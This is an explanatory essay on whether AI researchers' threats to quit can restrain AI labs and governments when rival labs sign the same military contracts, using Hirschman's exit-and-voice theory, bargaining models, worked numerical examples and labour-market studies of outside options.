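# Quitting as a check on AI companies and governments when rival employers adopt the same policies

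## How quitting could restrain an AI company

Employees who object to an employer's policy can quit or threaten to quit, and an employer that needs them may change the policy to keep them. Staff at AI companies have used this pressure since at least 2018, first against military contracts and later also against the race to build more capable models. The threat is usually strongest when the employees could get jobs at another company that does not do what they object to.

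A research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, might object to the company's contract with the US military. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia among them. If every company that would hire the engineer has signed the same terms, changing employers won't change what her work goes towards. Her managers know this, so they may doubt that she will leave.

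People still quit AI companies when rival employers look similar, but it is less clear that their quitting restrains anyone. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. In her parting letter, she wrote that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society overall, and no rival could have met that objection by turning down a contract.

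### The labs and the government

In the AI industry, a lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. To Vima reported in *Top AI companies agree to Pentagon deals for classified work* that xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which is why SpaceX appears among the military's AI suppliers.

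Anthropic is the exception to the engineer's predicament. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" terms, which let the military use a supplier's AI for anything the law allows. Anthropic was the only model-maker to refuse, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and it continued to rule out mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September. It was still in force on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

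Someone who objects to "any lawful use" terms therefore has one large lab left to apply to, Anthropic, if it has an opening for her. But Anthropic is not an alternative for someone who objects to the AI race itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

As a customer, the US government can press the same terms on every AI lab at once. During its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, one official acknowledged that the fight was useful for setting the tone of talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The government is also an employer. By the War Department's count, more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform in the platform's first five months. The civilians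 among them can resign over a use they object to, but the country has no second defence department for them to move to.

### Exit, voice, outside options and convergence

*Exit* means leaving an employer, or threatening to, because of what it does. *Voice* means trying to change the employer's policy by speaking up, inside or in public, without relying on leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman drew this distinction in a 1970 book about customers and firms, and Freeman and Medoff first applied it to employees in 1984, according to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*. Most economists accept that firms try to respond when customers' preferences change, but *Hirschman and voice*, a chapter on borrowing his terms, stresses that applying them to employment requires much closer scrutiny of the power between employer and employee.

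Google's staff have protested without quitting. Close to 600 of them signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal when news of it leaked, and in May 2026 DeepMind workers in Britain voted to unionise over military contracts, as Fortune reported. Still, a petition probably carries more weight with managers who suspect that the signatories might quit.

A worker's *outside option* is the best alternative to their present job, taking into account pay, conditions and what the work contributes to. It may be a job at another lab or a university, or no job at all. For a few people, it is starting their own company. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three senior colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

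*Convergence* means that rival employers adopt the same policy on the disputed issue, so employees can no longer escape it by changing employers. Labs can converge on one issue, such as military contracts, while still differing on many others.

### Four conditions

Quitting can restrain an employer only if losing staff hurts it, the threat to quit is credible, the employer knows which policy is the cause, and it is free to change that policy. In the spring of 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to meet all four conditions to get Google to refuse the Pentagon's terms. He described the attempt in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

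**Quitting restrains a company only if the loss harms it.** Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He reasoned that a few stars drive the work, so losing ten of them might be enough, or perhaps only Dean, whose departure he thought could leave the Gemini project in shambles. This is a participant's guess, but the market for talent gives it some support. Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and "enormous leverage" for the people who receive them. It makes little difference here if rivals adopt the same policies, because a lab still loses its chief scientist when he quits. Matching policies may reduce the harm slightly, since an objector who finds no acceptable rival and leaves the industry does not strengthen a competitor.

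**The threat has to be credible.** A threat to quit is credible if the person making it would be better off carrying it out than dropping it. When rival employers adopt the same policies, they weaken quitting as a check mainly by making such threats less credible. Suppose an engineer would give up $150,000 a year to stop contributing to a military contract, and a lab without such a contract offers her $100,000 less than she earns now. Moving would leave her $50,000 better off by her own valuation, so her employer should believe her threat. If the other lab then signs the same kind of contract, moving would cost her $100,000 and she would still be contributing to military work. She could avoid that work at a university, but the job would pay $300,000 less, which is twice what avoiding it is worth to her. She therefore stays, and her manager can expect her to.

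A threat by Dean to quit would not have depended on a rival employer having better policies. Turner noted that Dean was presumably rich and that every technology company would want him. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 neither to take part in nor to support lethal autonomous weapons, so quitting would have meant keeping his word. Such a pledge makes backing down harder, but only while people expect signatories to honour it. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argued that each pledge-signer who stays after such a deal makes the next commitment worth less. He also inferred that Dean never threatened to quit, because the contract Google signed contains no binding limits. That inference is shaky because Dean could have made the threat and failed to change the contract.

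Some people would give up almost anything to stop doing the work. Turner left on 9 June 2026, joined no other AI company and was unemployed when he wrote the article. Threats like his remain credible when rival employers adopt the same policies, but the company no longer faces a credible threat from the larger group who would have moved to a comparable job and will not give up their careers. Managers cannot easily tell beforehand which group an employee belongs to.

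**The employer has to know which policy the employee objects to.** Turner expected Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to answer a vague complaint with a vague promise. He wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules so that Dean could answer precisely if Pichai asked what it would take to keep him. Dean did not take on the role Turner had planned for him. When Dean left months later, Turner could find no public information linking his departure to the Pentagon deal. By then, Google had lost other senior researchers to competing labs and its next model was months late, so an outsider could explain Dean's departure in several ways.

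When rival employers adopt the same policies, researchers' motives for quitting are no harder to judge than before, and may be easier. A researcher who moves from one signatory to another is evidently not leaving because of the contract. One who quits without another job is probably trying to get away from something, and can say what it is.

**The employer has to be free to change the policy.** A memo of 9 January 2026 gave the Pentagon's AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, and the treatment of Anthropic then showed that a company could suffer for refusing. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google can argue that other companies agreed too, and that holding out would carry serious legal and business risks. Turner disputes that Google had no choice. He argues that it could have offered the military a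 defined set of uses, and that even after signing it could have lobbied Congress for legal limits.

If AI labs adopted the same policies by copying one another, each is still free to change them. But if one powerful customer pushed them all to the same terms, that pressure also makes it hard for any one lab to turn back. An employee who objects then has neither a rival lab with different terms to move to nor an employer able to give way.

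When AI suppliers adopt the same policies, the customer is also better protected against resignations at any one of them. Axios reported that a senior official conceded in February that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. By May the department had eight suppliers and was designing its systems to avoid depending on any one of them. If staff forced a single lab to withdraw now, the military would lose much less than it would have a few months earlier.

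### Pay, promises and conduct

Rival labs can become similar in pay, in their safety promises, or in the disputed conduct itself, and each affects quitting differently. Similar pay strengthens an objector's threat to quit. If the other lab had matched the engineer's salary before it signed the contract, she could have moved there without a pay cut. Quitting works best as a check when labs offer similar pay but differ in the disputed conduct.

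Job-seekers can see a company's promises, but these are a poor guide to its conduct. OpenAI said that its Pentagon deal protected the same limits Anthropic had insisted on, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Contracts that share the phrase "any lawful" can also differ. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee something about domestic surveillance that Google's did not, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the text. Once a model runs on a classified network, the company's own staff may never learn what it does there. An employee who objects to their lab's policies can therefore move to a lab that sounds better but isn't, or stay because a rival's terms sound the same when they are actually different.

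The threat of quitting loses its force when rival labs' conduct converges, and they can converge on a strict standard as well as a lax one. In February, Turner hoped that Google would join Anthropic in saying no. Had the other labs followed, employees of the first one to break ranks and sign would have had several acceptable places to go. Quitting is good at punishing a lab that behaves worse than its rivals, but it has little effect on a fault they all share. It can therefore help to keep a strict common standard in place but does little to change a lax one, unless some lab sees a chance to recruit the objectors by breaking away.

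In a sign of growing support for regulation, OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting such laws. People close to the labs said executives were also responding to a political backlash and safety incidents, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to employees.

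### Lost labour and public signal

A resignation deprives an employer of someone's work, and it can also send a public signal. The four conditions mostly concern the lost work, where the employer weighs the cost of replacing a person against the cost of changing a policy. A public signal works through colleagues, customers, legislators or voters, who may put their own pressure on the employer. The signal can matter even when the employer could fill the post within a week.

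When rival employers adopt the same policies, quitting may remain more effective as a signal than as a threat. A researcher who quits into unemployment gives much stronger evidence of sincerity than one who leaves for a better-paid job at another lab, and a researcher who objects to a policy is more likely to face unemployment if every rival has adopted it. Departures can also embolden people who stay. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several colleagues still employed there publicly endorsed his concerns.

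Employee dissent can also make customers wary. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in March 2026 because the company had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Employees' signatures on a court brief supporting Anthropic added to the worry that Google might back out again. Most of the dissenters who worried these officials had not quit. Google and the Pentagon still signed a deal, though the officials' wariness may have slowed it.

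Quitting works as a signal only if employees are free to say why they left and their audience is able to act. In November 2026, DeepMind researchers were contesting clauses in older contracts that ban criticism of the company for life, although Google says it does not apply them to former employees, as Radar Digital reported in *Google DeepMind* (2026). Even so, multiple other employees had said publicly by August that they resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to Axios. The deal was still in place in October, when Liguori resigned over it.

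## What theory predicts when all employers are alike

In the second chapter of his 1970 book, Hirschman considered a market in which every firm's product has the same fault. A dissatisfied customer switches to another firm, finds the same fault and moves on. Each firm gains its rivals' unhappy customers about as fast as it loses its own, so sales hold steady and no firm fixes the fault. He headed the passage "Competition as collusive behavior" because the firms do about as well as if they had agreed to leave the fault alone. In an article with the same title as the book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) pointed out that such a firm may not even learn that its customers are unhappy.

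AI labs could exchange objectors in the same way. If one researcher left Google for OpenAI and another went the other way, both labs would still have a full staff and a Pentagon contract. But changing jobs is much harder than changing brands, and Hirschman's customers keep moving because they discover the fault only by using the product. A researcher who has read that the rival signed the same terms will probably stay where she is. Researchers are more likely to move between labs like this when only insiders can see the problem, such as rushed safety tests. Someone could quit over rushed tests and learn only after joining the next lab that it rushes them too.

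In his fifth chapter, Hirschman argued that a badly run firm can benefit from losing customers, because those who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained the most if they had stayed. A monopolist who values a quiet life over maximum profit may welcome a small competitor that takes them away. Some rulers have deliberately let their opponents leave for the same reason. In the later article, Hirschman described how Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of discontented Cubans emigrate. Castro would otherwise have needed an all-powerful secret police to keep them quiet, but Cuba lost a lot of skilled labour. When the organiser of a staff petition resigns from a lab, her managers likewise lose both a researcher and a critic, and they may value the calm more than her work.

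### Leave, protest or stay

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) recasts Hirschman's ideas as a game between a citizen and a government. The game works just as well with a researcher and a lab.

Before the game starts, the lab has taken from the researcher something she values at 1. Say she joined on the understanding that her work would never go to the military, and the lab has now signed a military contract. She moves first and can leave, stay and say nothing, or protest, which reduces her payoff by c because of the effort and risk. If she protests, the lab either gives way or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses between leaving and staying.

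In the payoffs below, staying in silence counts as 0 for her, and leaving is worth E. L is what the lab gains by keeping her.

| What happens | Researcher gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the lab gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, the lab ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the lab ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

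We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. A researcher whose protest has failed leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. The lab can predict this. If it expects her to stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it ignores her however valuable she is. If it expects her to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way when L is above 1. The researcher also looks ahead, so she protests only if she expects to win and winning is worth at least as much to her as leaving, which requires E to be no higher than 1 − c.

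Suppose L is 1.5, c is 0.2 and E is 0.3. The researcher protests, the lab gives way because doing so leaves it with 1.5 rather than 1, and she ends up with 0.8. Then every rival signs the same kind of contract, and E drops to −0.4. Her value to the lab hasn't changed, but the lab would now get 2.5 by ignoring her. She knows this, so she says nothing.

She also needs the lab to depend on her. If L were 0.8, the lab would keep the contract and let her leave, even if she had a good job waiting elsewhere. Clark, Golder and Golder criticise Hirschman for taking this dependence for granted. They also disagree with his view that decline is an accident managers would correct if they heard about it. The government in their game knows what it has taken and wants to keep it. Hirschman's account suits lapses that managers have missed, but Google's managers knew they had signed with the Pentagon, so the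 game is the better guide to that dispute.

In a longer version of the game, the lab first decides whether to take the benefit. A lab that depends on the researcher and knows she can leave never takes it, so she gets her way without complaining. Silence is therefore hard to interpret, because staff may be quiet either because their power deterred managers from trying anything or because they have too little power to see any point in complaining. A list of public protests will therefore tend to leave out the most powerful staff.

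The lab may not know whether a particular researcher would leave. People who would never leave can then protest alongside those who would, and the lab may give way to all of them. If p is the probability that a protester would leave if ignored, ignoring her brings the lab 1 + (1 − p)L on average, and giving way brings L. The lab gives way when p is above 1/L, which is 2/3 if L is 1.5. When a rival signs the same contract, managers can lower their estimate of p for nearly everyone, so researchers who were bluffing lose influence too.

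### Why a poor alternative may be worth nothing

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gives a more precise result about how much an alternative is worth. It studies two parties who take turns making offers. When neither party loses much by waiting, they settle close to the division that the mathematician John Nash had derived from general principles, which in the simplest case is half each.

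Suppose a researcher and a lab have 10 to divide and would each get 5, and she then receives an offer worth 3 from another employer. She still gets 5, because the lab knows she wouldn't leave a deal worth 5 for one worth 3. If the other offer is worth 7, the lab has to match it and she gets 7. An older method would give her 6.5 when the offer is worth 3, because it treats the 3 as already hers and splits the remaining 7 equally.

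Economists call this the outside-option principle. An alternative worse than the current deal doesn't change the deal, and a better one raises it only to the value of the alternative. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) had people bargain in a laboratory and found that the principle predicted the results well compared with the older method.

Under the principle, an objector has leverage only if moving is worth more to her than her present job. Moving becomes less attractive as rivals sign military contracts, and once she would rather stay, further declines in her alternatives don't reduce her leverage. Small improvements don't help her either if she would still rather stay. If a university raised its salaries from a third of what a lab pays to a half, a researcher who would still turn the job down could demand no more from her lab than before.

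The principle has exceptions. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) analyses a seller who can deal with either of two buyers, much as a researcher can deal with either of two labs. If one buyer values the sale at 10 and the other at 7, the principle predicts a price of 7, but the paper finds that any price from 5 to 10 is possible, because what the seller could get from the second buyer depends on what everyone expects to happen next. If everyone expects her to return to the same buyer after talks fail, the buyers barely compete and the price can fall towards 5. If refusing her terms would lead her into long and fruitless talks with the other buyer, the first may pay nearly 10 to avoid the delay, so even a poor alternative helps her. The principle holds if failed talks with a buyer don't make a deal with that buyer far more likely, and if the seller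 never opens talks hoping that they will fail.

Having an alternative can also leave a party worse off. In *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, Watson considered a case in which only one party can break off and doing so wastes almost nothing. That party may end up with little more than its outside payoff, even if it would have got more with no alternative. These exceptions need rather particular expectations or circumstances, so the principle remains a reasonable starting point. Labour economists have measured how closely real wages follow it.

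### Twenty objectors and one contract

The same reasoning applies to a lab deciding whether to sign a military contract worth 50. The lab employs 20 researchers who object to military work. Each brings in 10 and is paid 6, so the lab makes 4 on each. Changing employers costs a researcher 1, and a job outside the field pays 2. Working for a lab with a military contract has a moral cost of 3 for 17 of the researchers and 6 for the other three.

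Suppose first that a rival lab refuses such contracts and would hire all 20 at the same pay. If the lab signs, each of the 17 would get 3 by staying (her pay of 6 minus the moral cost of 3) and 5 by moving. The three stronger objectors would get 0 by staying and 5 by moving. All 20 would leave, which would cost the lab 80. That is more than the contract is worth, so the lab refuses it.

If the rival has already signed a contract of its own, each of the 17 would get 3 by staying, 2 by moving to the rival and 1 by leaving the field, so they stay. Moving to the rival is worse than staying because they would pay to move and still bear the same moral burden. The three stronger objectors would get 0 by staying and 1 by leaving the field, so they leave. The lab loses 12 when they go but gains 50 by signing, so it signs.

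The number of openings at the rival also matters. The lab backs down only if at least 13 researchers would leave, because 12 departures cost it 48 and 13 cost it 52. Suppose the rival refuses military work but has only five openings. If five of the 17 take them and the three stronger objectors leave the field, the lab signs because losing eight people costs it only 32.

### Two labs deciding at once

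Now suppose the rival is an identical lab with 20 objectors and its own contract offer. If only one lab signs, the other hires all 20 of the signer's objectors and gains g from their work, after paying them. The table shows the result for one lab, compared with neither signing.

| | Other lab refuses | Other lab signs |
|---|---|---|
| This lab refuses | 0 | g |
| This lab signs | −30 | 38 |

If the other lab refuses, signing brings in 50 and costs 80, so this lab refuses too. Both labs refusing is therefore stable. If the other lab signs, this lab can make 38 by signing (50 minus the 12 it loses when its three strongest objectors leave) or g by refusing. Both labs signing is stable only if g is below 38.

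If each newcomer were worth 4 to the holdout, as she was to her old lab, g would be 80. She may be worth less, because she has to share computing power with the holdout's existing staff. If the newcomers are worth more than 1.9 each on average, g is above 38, so each lab does better by refusing whatever the other does, and neither signs. A growing lab with plenty of computing power might get that much from each newcomer, but a lab that already has nearly all the researchers it can use would not.

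When g is below 38, the labs may both refuse or both sign, depending on what each expects the other to do. Suppose each newcomer is worth only 1 to the holdout, so that g is 20. A lab that thinks its rival will sign with probability p expects 38p − 30(1 − p) from signing and 20p from refusing, so it signs if p is above 0.625. A customer who wants both labs to sign therefore has good reason to persuade each that the other is about to. The labs also have a reason to talk to each other, since each makes 38 if both sign and nothing if both refuse.

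### A government that punishes refusal

Suppose the customer is a government that imposes a penalty of 50 on any lab that refuses, much as the Pentagon penalised Anthropic. Let g be 80, its maximum in this example, reached when the holdout makes the full 4 on each of the 20 researchers it hires. Without a penalty, neither lab would sign.

| With g at 80 and a penalty of 50 | Other lab refuses | Other lab signs |
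|---|---|---|
| This lab refuses | −50 | 30 |
| This lab signs | −30 | 38 |

Signing is now the better choice in both columns, so both labs sign. If the other lab refuses, this one loses 30 by signing and 50 by refusing, so it would sign even though all 20 researchers would leave. Their threat to leave is credible, and losing them would hurt the lab badly, but the threat doesn't change the lab's decision.

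A smaller penalty can lead one lab to sign and the other to refuse. With a penalty of 40, a lab whose rival refuses would sign, because it would lose 30 by signing and 40 by refusing. A lab whose rival signs would refuse, because it would get 40 after the penalty (80 minus 40), compared with 38 from signing. A penalty large enough to make other labs sign can therefore still leave a single holdout, such as Anthropic. Anthropic may also have had motives other than profit, which the example leaves out.

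### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that nobody replaces the researchers who leave. Suppose the lab could replace each of them with someone equally good at a cost of 2. Losing all 20 would then cost it 40, and it would sign the contract even if the rival refused military work and had room for everyone. Resignations stop the contract only if each one costs the lab more than 2.5.

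The example also treats the researchers as equally productive. If one of the three strongest objectors yielded 50 instead of 10 for the same pay, losing her would cost the lab 44. Losing all three would cost 52, and the lab would refuse the contract even after its rival had signed. One very productive researcher can therefore make the lab refuse when the 17 cannot, provided that she objects strongly enough to leave the field.

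Pay is also fixed in this example. If the lab could offer raises when the rival refuses military work, it could keep each of the 17 for an extra 2, or 34 in all. Keeping the other three would take a salary of 11 each, more than they bring in, so the lab would let them go and lose 12. The total cost would be 46, which makes signing worthwhile after all. This works only if the lab can tell who the objectors are. If it also had to give the raise to three colleagues who don't mind the contract, the total would rise to 52 and the lab would refuse to sign.

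The example assumes that researchers object to working for a lab that has a contract. Some researchers care less about their own part in military work than about whether the work goes ahead. Moving to a lab without a contract does little for such a researcher if her old lab signs anyway, and in the example one resignation never stops the contract. She would have reason to quit only if she expected about 12 others to do the same.

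Finally, everyone in this example decides alone, but the 17 who stay after both labs have signed still object to the contract and might act together.

### Protest by people who cannot leave

Hirschman thought that people may protest harder because they have nowhere else to go. His example was the American Democrats furthest from the political centre, who won the 1972 presidential nomination for George McGovern. Under the standard theory of elections, their party could have ignored them because they had no other party to vote for.

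We can expect the same of employees for several reasons. Few people want to be the only one protesting, so each waits to see whether others will join. When a change affects everyone at once and nobody can escape it alone, each has more reason to think the others will. People who stay in one workplace for years also get to know and trust one another, which makes organising easier, and steady departures weaken that trust. Finally, an employer seldom knows exactly how much its staff will put up with, so it may back down at the first signs of organisation, before they have shown that they could do it real damage.

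*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) added the cost of organising to the theory. In the model, the leaders and members of an organisation divide something worth 1. If the members are unorganised, the leaders offer them just enough to keep them from leaving. If the members pay a cost to organise, they can bargain, and they get that same amount plus half of whatever the two sides gain by staying together.

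Suppose leaving is worth 0.4 to the members, and their departure would leave the leaders with 0.2. Unorganised members get 0.4 and organised members get 0.6. If organising itself uses up 0.3, it isn't worthwhile, because it gains them only 0.2. Then rival organisations adopt the same policies, and leaving is worth only 0.1. Unorganised members would now get 0.1 and organised members 0.45, so they organise. The policy has moved slightly in their favour, from 0.4 to 0.45, because leaving is worth less. But after subtracting the 0.3 used up by organising, they keep only 0.15, compared with 0.4 before. An outsider who cares only about restraining the lab might welcome the change, even though it leaves the members much worse off. If organising used up 0.4, they wouldn't attempt it, and the leaders could offer them as little as 0.1.

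Leaders in this model always want to make organising harder. They may be willing to make leaving easier, because people with a good way out have less reason to organise. East Germany encouraged some of its most vocal opponents to move to the West, as Gehlbach notes, while it kept protest risky for those who remained.

A strike at the lab with 20 objectors would involve similar gains and losses. After both labs have signed, one of the 17 gets a payoff of 3 if she keeps working quietly. If all 20 stop work and the lab cancels the contract, she gets 6. If the strike fails and the lab dismisses her, she can move to the other lab and get 2. She should join if she thinks the chance of success is better than one in four. If the other lab had refused military work, she could have moved there and got 5. A successful strike would then have gained her only 1 more, and she would have lost nothing if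 it failed. She therefore has more to gain and more to lose from striking when there is no acceptable rival.

The lab's obvious reply is to wait. Each striker would rather go back to work for a payoff of 3 than move for 2, and the managers know this. In the game devised by Clark, Golder and Golder, the lab ignores anyone who won't leave in the end, so it would ignore the strikers. But a strike costs the lab money while it lasts, and a group whose members trust one another may hold out longer than managers expect.

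Studies from outside the AI industry suggest that people protest more when it is harder to leave. In a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, which Hirschman discusses, the political scientists Orbell and Uno asked residents how they planned to deal with neighbourhood problems. Black residents were more likely to turn to political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which gave Black residents fewer places to move to. He also cites J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found more socialist voters and more militant workers in provinces with little emigration. The provinces also had different systems of land ownership, so emigration probably explains only part of the pattern.

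In the 1990s, by contrast, many Russian workers quietly accepted long delays in their wages instead of protesting. The delays were concentrated at companies that dominated the local job market. Gehlbach explains that these employers had little to fear from workers quitting, so workers could expect little from organising.

The two sides read the fall of East Germany differently. The country was mostly quiet for decades while its borders were closed, and mass protest broke out in 1989, after Hungary had opened its border with Austria. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that the protesters had gained influence because they could now leave. But Gehlbach points out that protest had also become less dangerous that year, since the Soviet Union had not intervened when Poland and Hungary made political reforms. Because both changes came at once, it is hard to say how much the open border contributed.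 Pfaff and Kim, whose local figures Gehlbach cites, found that where few people were leaving, higher emigration went with more protest, but where many were leaving, it went with less.

### The trouble with a mediocre way out

People may have the least influence over an organisation when leaving is moderately difficult, rather than easy or very hard. Leonard Schoppa proposed this in work on policy change in Japan, as Gehlbach reports. He argued that organisations reform when very few people leave, because those who stay protest, or when so many leave that the departures themselves do damage. When a moderate number leave, neither the protest nor the loss of people puts enough pressure on the organisation to reform.

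In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) gives another reason to doubt that a mediocre alternative helps. The paper is about federations, whose member governments all benefit from common rules, such as free trade between them, but are all tempted to bend those rules a little. They limit this by retaliating when the breaches seem too large. Retaliation hurts everyone, including the governments that carry it out, so a government that could do tolerably well outside the federation may prefer to leave when retaliation starts. To keep it in, the others have to agree on milder punishments, which lead everyone to cheat more. In Bednar's example of three governments and a punishment of 2, each holds back a ninth of what it should contribute. By the same formula, a punishment of 1 would double that to two-ninths.

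In this model, an alternative makes no difference if it is so poor that nobody would take it even in bad times. If it is better than a well-run federation, the federation breaks up and its members are better off. Between these two cases, improving the alternative does harm. Cooperation first weakens, and then the federation can no longer survive its first serious quarrel, even though every member would prefer a working federation to life outside.

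Researchers who agree to refuse a project together have a similar problem. They have to sit through an unpleasant standoff with their managers, and anyone with a passable offer elsewhere may leave halfway through. Among labs that promise one another to refuse the same contracts, a lab with a decent alternative could pull out as soon as keeping the promise becomes expensive. The comparison is imperfect because Bednar's governments are all alike and can hurt one another badly, whereas researchers can do little to a colleague who gives in except express their disapproval.

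An acceptable rival with only a few vacancies may therefore both help and hurt people trying to change a lab's policy from inside. In the worked example, suppose the three strongest objectors and two of the others take the five openings. The lab loses 20, signs a contract worth 50 and still has 15 objectors, but the five who left may well have been organising the rest. Researchers who object to "any lawful use" terms could be in much the same position in late 2026, depending on how many of them Anthropic is willing to hire.

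## What labour-market studies show about outside options

In theory, a worker gains little from an alternative that she wouldn't take. Labour economists have mostly tested this by looking at pay, because official records track the pay of millions of people from year to year. They mainly study ordinary employees in countries such as Germany, Denmark and Austria, few of whom earn nearly as much as an AI researcher.

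A lab can raise one engineer's pay without raising anyone else's, but it can't cancel a military contract for her alone. Workers who can use job offers to get raises may therefore still be unable to use them to change policy. If an outside option doesn't even improve a worker's pay, it is unlikely to have much effect on policy, because a raise usually costs the employer less than a policy change.

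### Counting the jobs a worker could have

Because there is no record of the jobs a person could have had, Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, infer them from the jobs that similar people hold. A worker could probably do many kinds of job if people with her age, education and training do, but she has few outside options if nearly all of them do one kind of work for one kind of employer.

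In Caldwell and Danieli's model, a worker and a job together produce a total value, the sum of output and amenities. Amenities are everything besides pay that the worker values, such as flexible hours or a short commute. The wage divides the total between her and the employer. The market settles when no worker and employer could both do better by leaving their current partners for each other, so each employer has to give a worker at least as much as she could get elsewhere. Caldwell and Danieli don't discuss moral objections, but the model can easily include them by treating a military contract as an amenity with a negative value for someone who objects to military work.

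They summarise each worker's alternatives in a number called the outside options index:

index = −Σ f(z) × log[f(z) / g(z)]

Here f(z) is the share of people like her who hold jobs of type z, and g(z) is that type's share of all jobs. The sum over all job types is called relative entropy, and it measures how far f differs from g. The index is minus this sum, so its maximum is 0, which a worker gets if people like her hold every type of job in proportion to how common it is. The more they cluster in a few types, the further the index falls below 0.

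If workers similar to a given worker are spread evenly over a share p of all jobs and hold no others, that worker's index equals log p. The average German worker in 2014 scored −4.82, equivalent to similar workers being spread evenly over 0.8% of jobs. For a worker one standard deviation above the average, the equivalent share was 2.1%.

To check that the index measures real alternatives, Caldwell and Danieli followed 13,404 people who had lost their jobs in 581 mass layoffs. They compared people from the same layoff, who all had to turn to their outside options at the same time. A year later, those who had scored one point higher on the index were earning more, by about 10% of their old pay.

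The effect on wages is harder to isolate, because people with many alternatives may also be the most productive. Caldwell and Danieli therefore compared people in the same industry who lived in regions with different mixes of other industries. Some of those other industries grew nationwide between 2004 and 2014, which gave people living near them more alternatives without making them better at their own jobs. Having 10% more options raised pay by 1.7%, and based on the standard error in their slides, the true figure is probably between 0.5% and 3%. A growing industry might also raise pay nearby by increasing local spending, but the effect was at least as large in industries that export much of what they make, which depend less on local customers.

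Caldwell and Danieli (2024) found in *Outside Options in the Labour Market* that differences in options explained about 20% of the pay gap between German men and women. The difference in options came almost entirely from distance, since women worked an average of 9.5 miles from home and men 15.8. A distant job gives women no leverage if they can't or won't travel to it, even if they have the skills for it.

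Moral objections narrow a person's options in much the same way. A researcher who will work only for a lab without a military contract has fewer alternatives than an equally able colleague who doesn't mind, so she should expect to have less bargaining power over her pay. If only one such lab is left and it knows why she applied, it could pay her less than she could get from a wider range of employers.

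Highly paid workers can have few alternatives. Doctors and pilots score low on the index because their training suits them to few jobs, yet they earn a lot because their work is valuable. AI researchers may also have few alternatives despite their high pay.

### What the index misses when every employer signs

Suppose four employers make up the whole market and differ only in whether they have military contracts. Engineers who object to these contracts will work only for employers without one, if any are left, and they spread themselves evenly among the employers they find acceptable. The employers sign military contracts one after another.

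| Employers that have signed | Where the objectors work | Their index |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 |
| One | The other three | −0.29 |
| Two | The other two | −0.69 |
| Three | The last one | −1.39 |
| All four | All four | 0 |

When three employers have signed, all the objectors work at the fourth, which has a quarter of the jobs, so their index is −log 4, or about −1.39. When the fourth employer signs too, the objectors have no reason to prefer it. They spread out evenly again, and the index returns to its maximum of 0, the same value as when nobody had signed. But they are worse off than at any earlier stage, because they can't avoid the contract by changing employers.

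If we applied the German estimate mechanically, the objectors' pay would fall by about a fifth as the first three employers signed and recover fully when the fourth did. The size of that swing means little because the estimate comes from much smaller changes in options. The recovery, though, shows a limit of the index, which measures how many options people have and takes the quality of those options as given. The index works well for a worker who gains or loses access to jobs, but it isn't designed for a case where every job gets worse at once.

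In the model, the loss appears as a fall in the total value of each match when the work becomes objectionable. But the objectors' pay may not change. If they are a small part of the workforce, employers can fill their places at the going rate with people who don't mind the contract, so no employer has to pay objectors extra to accept it. The objectors then bear the whole moral burden themselves, and data on pay and job changes would not show it.

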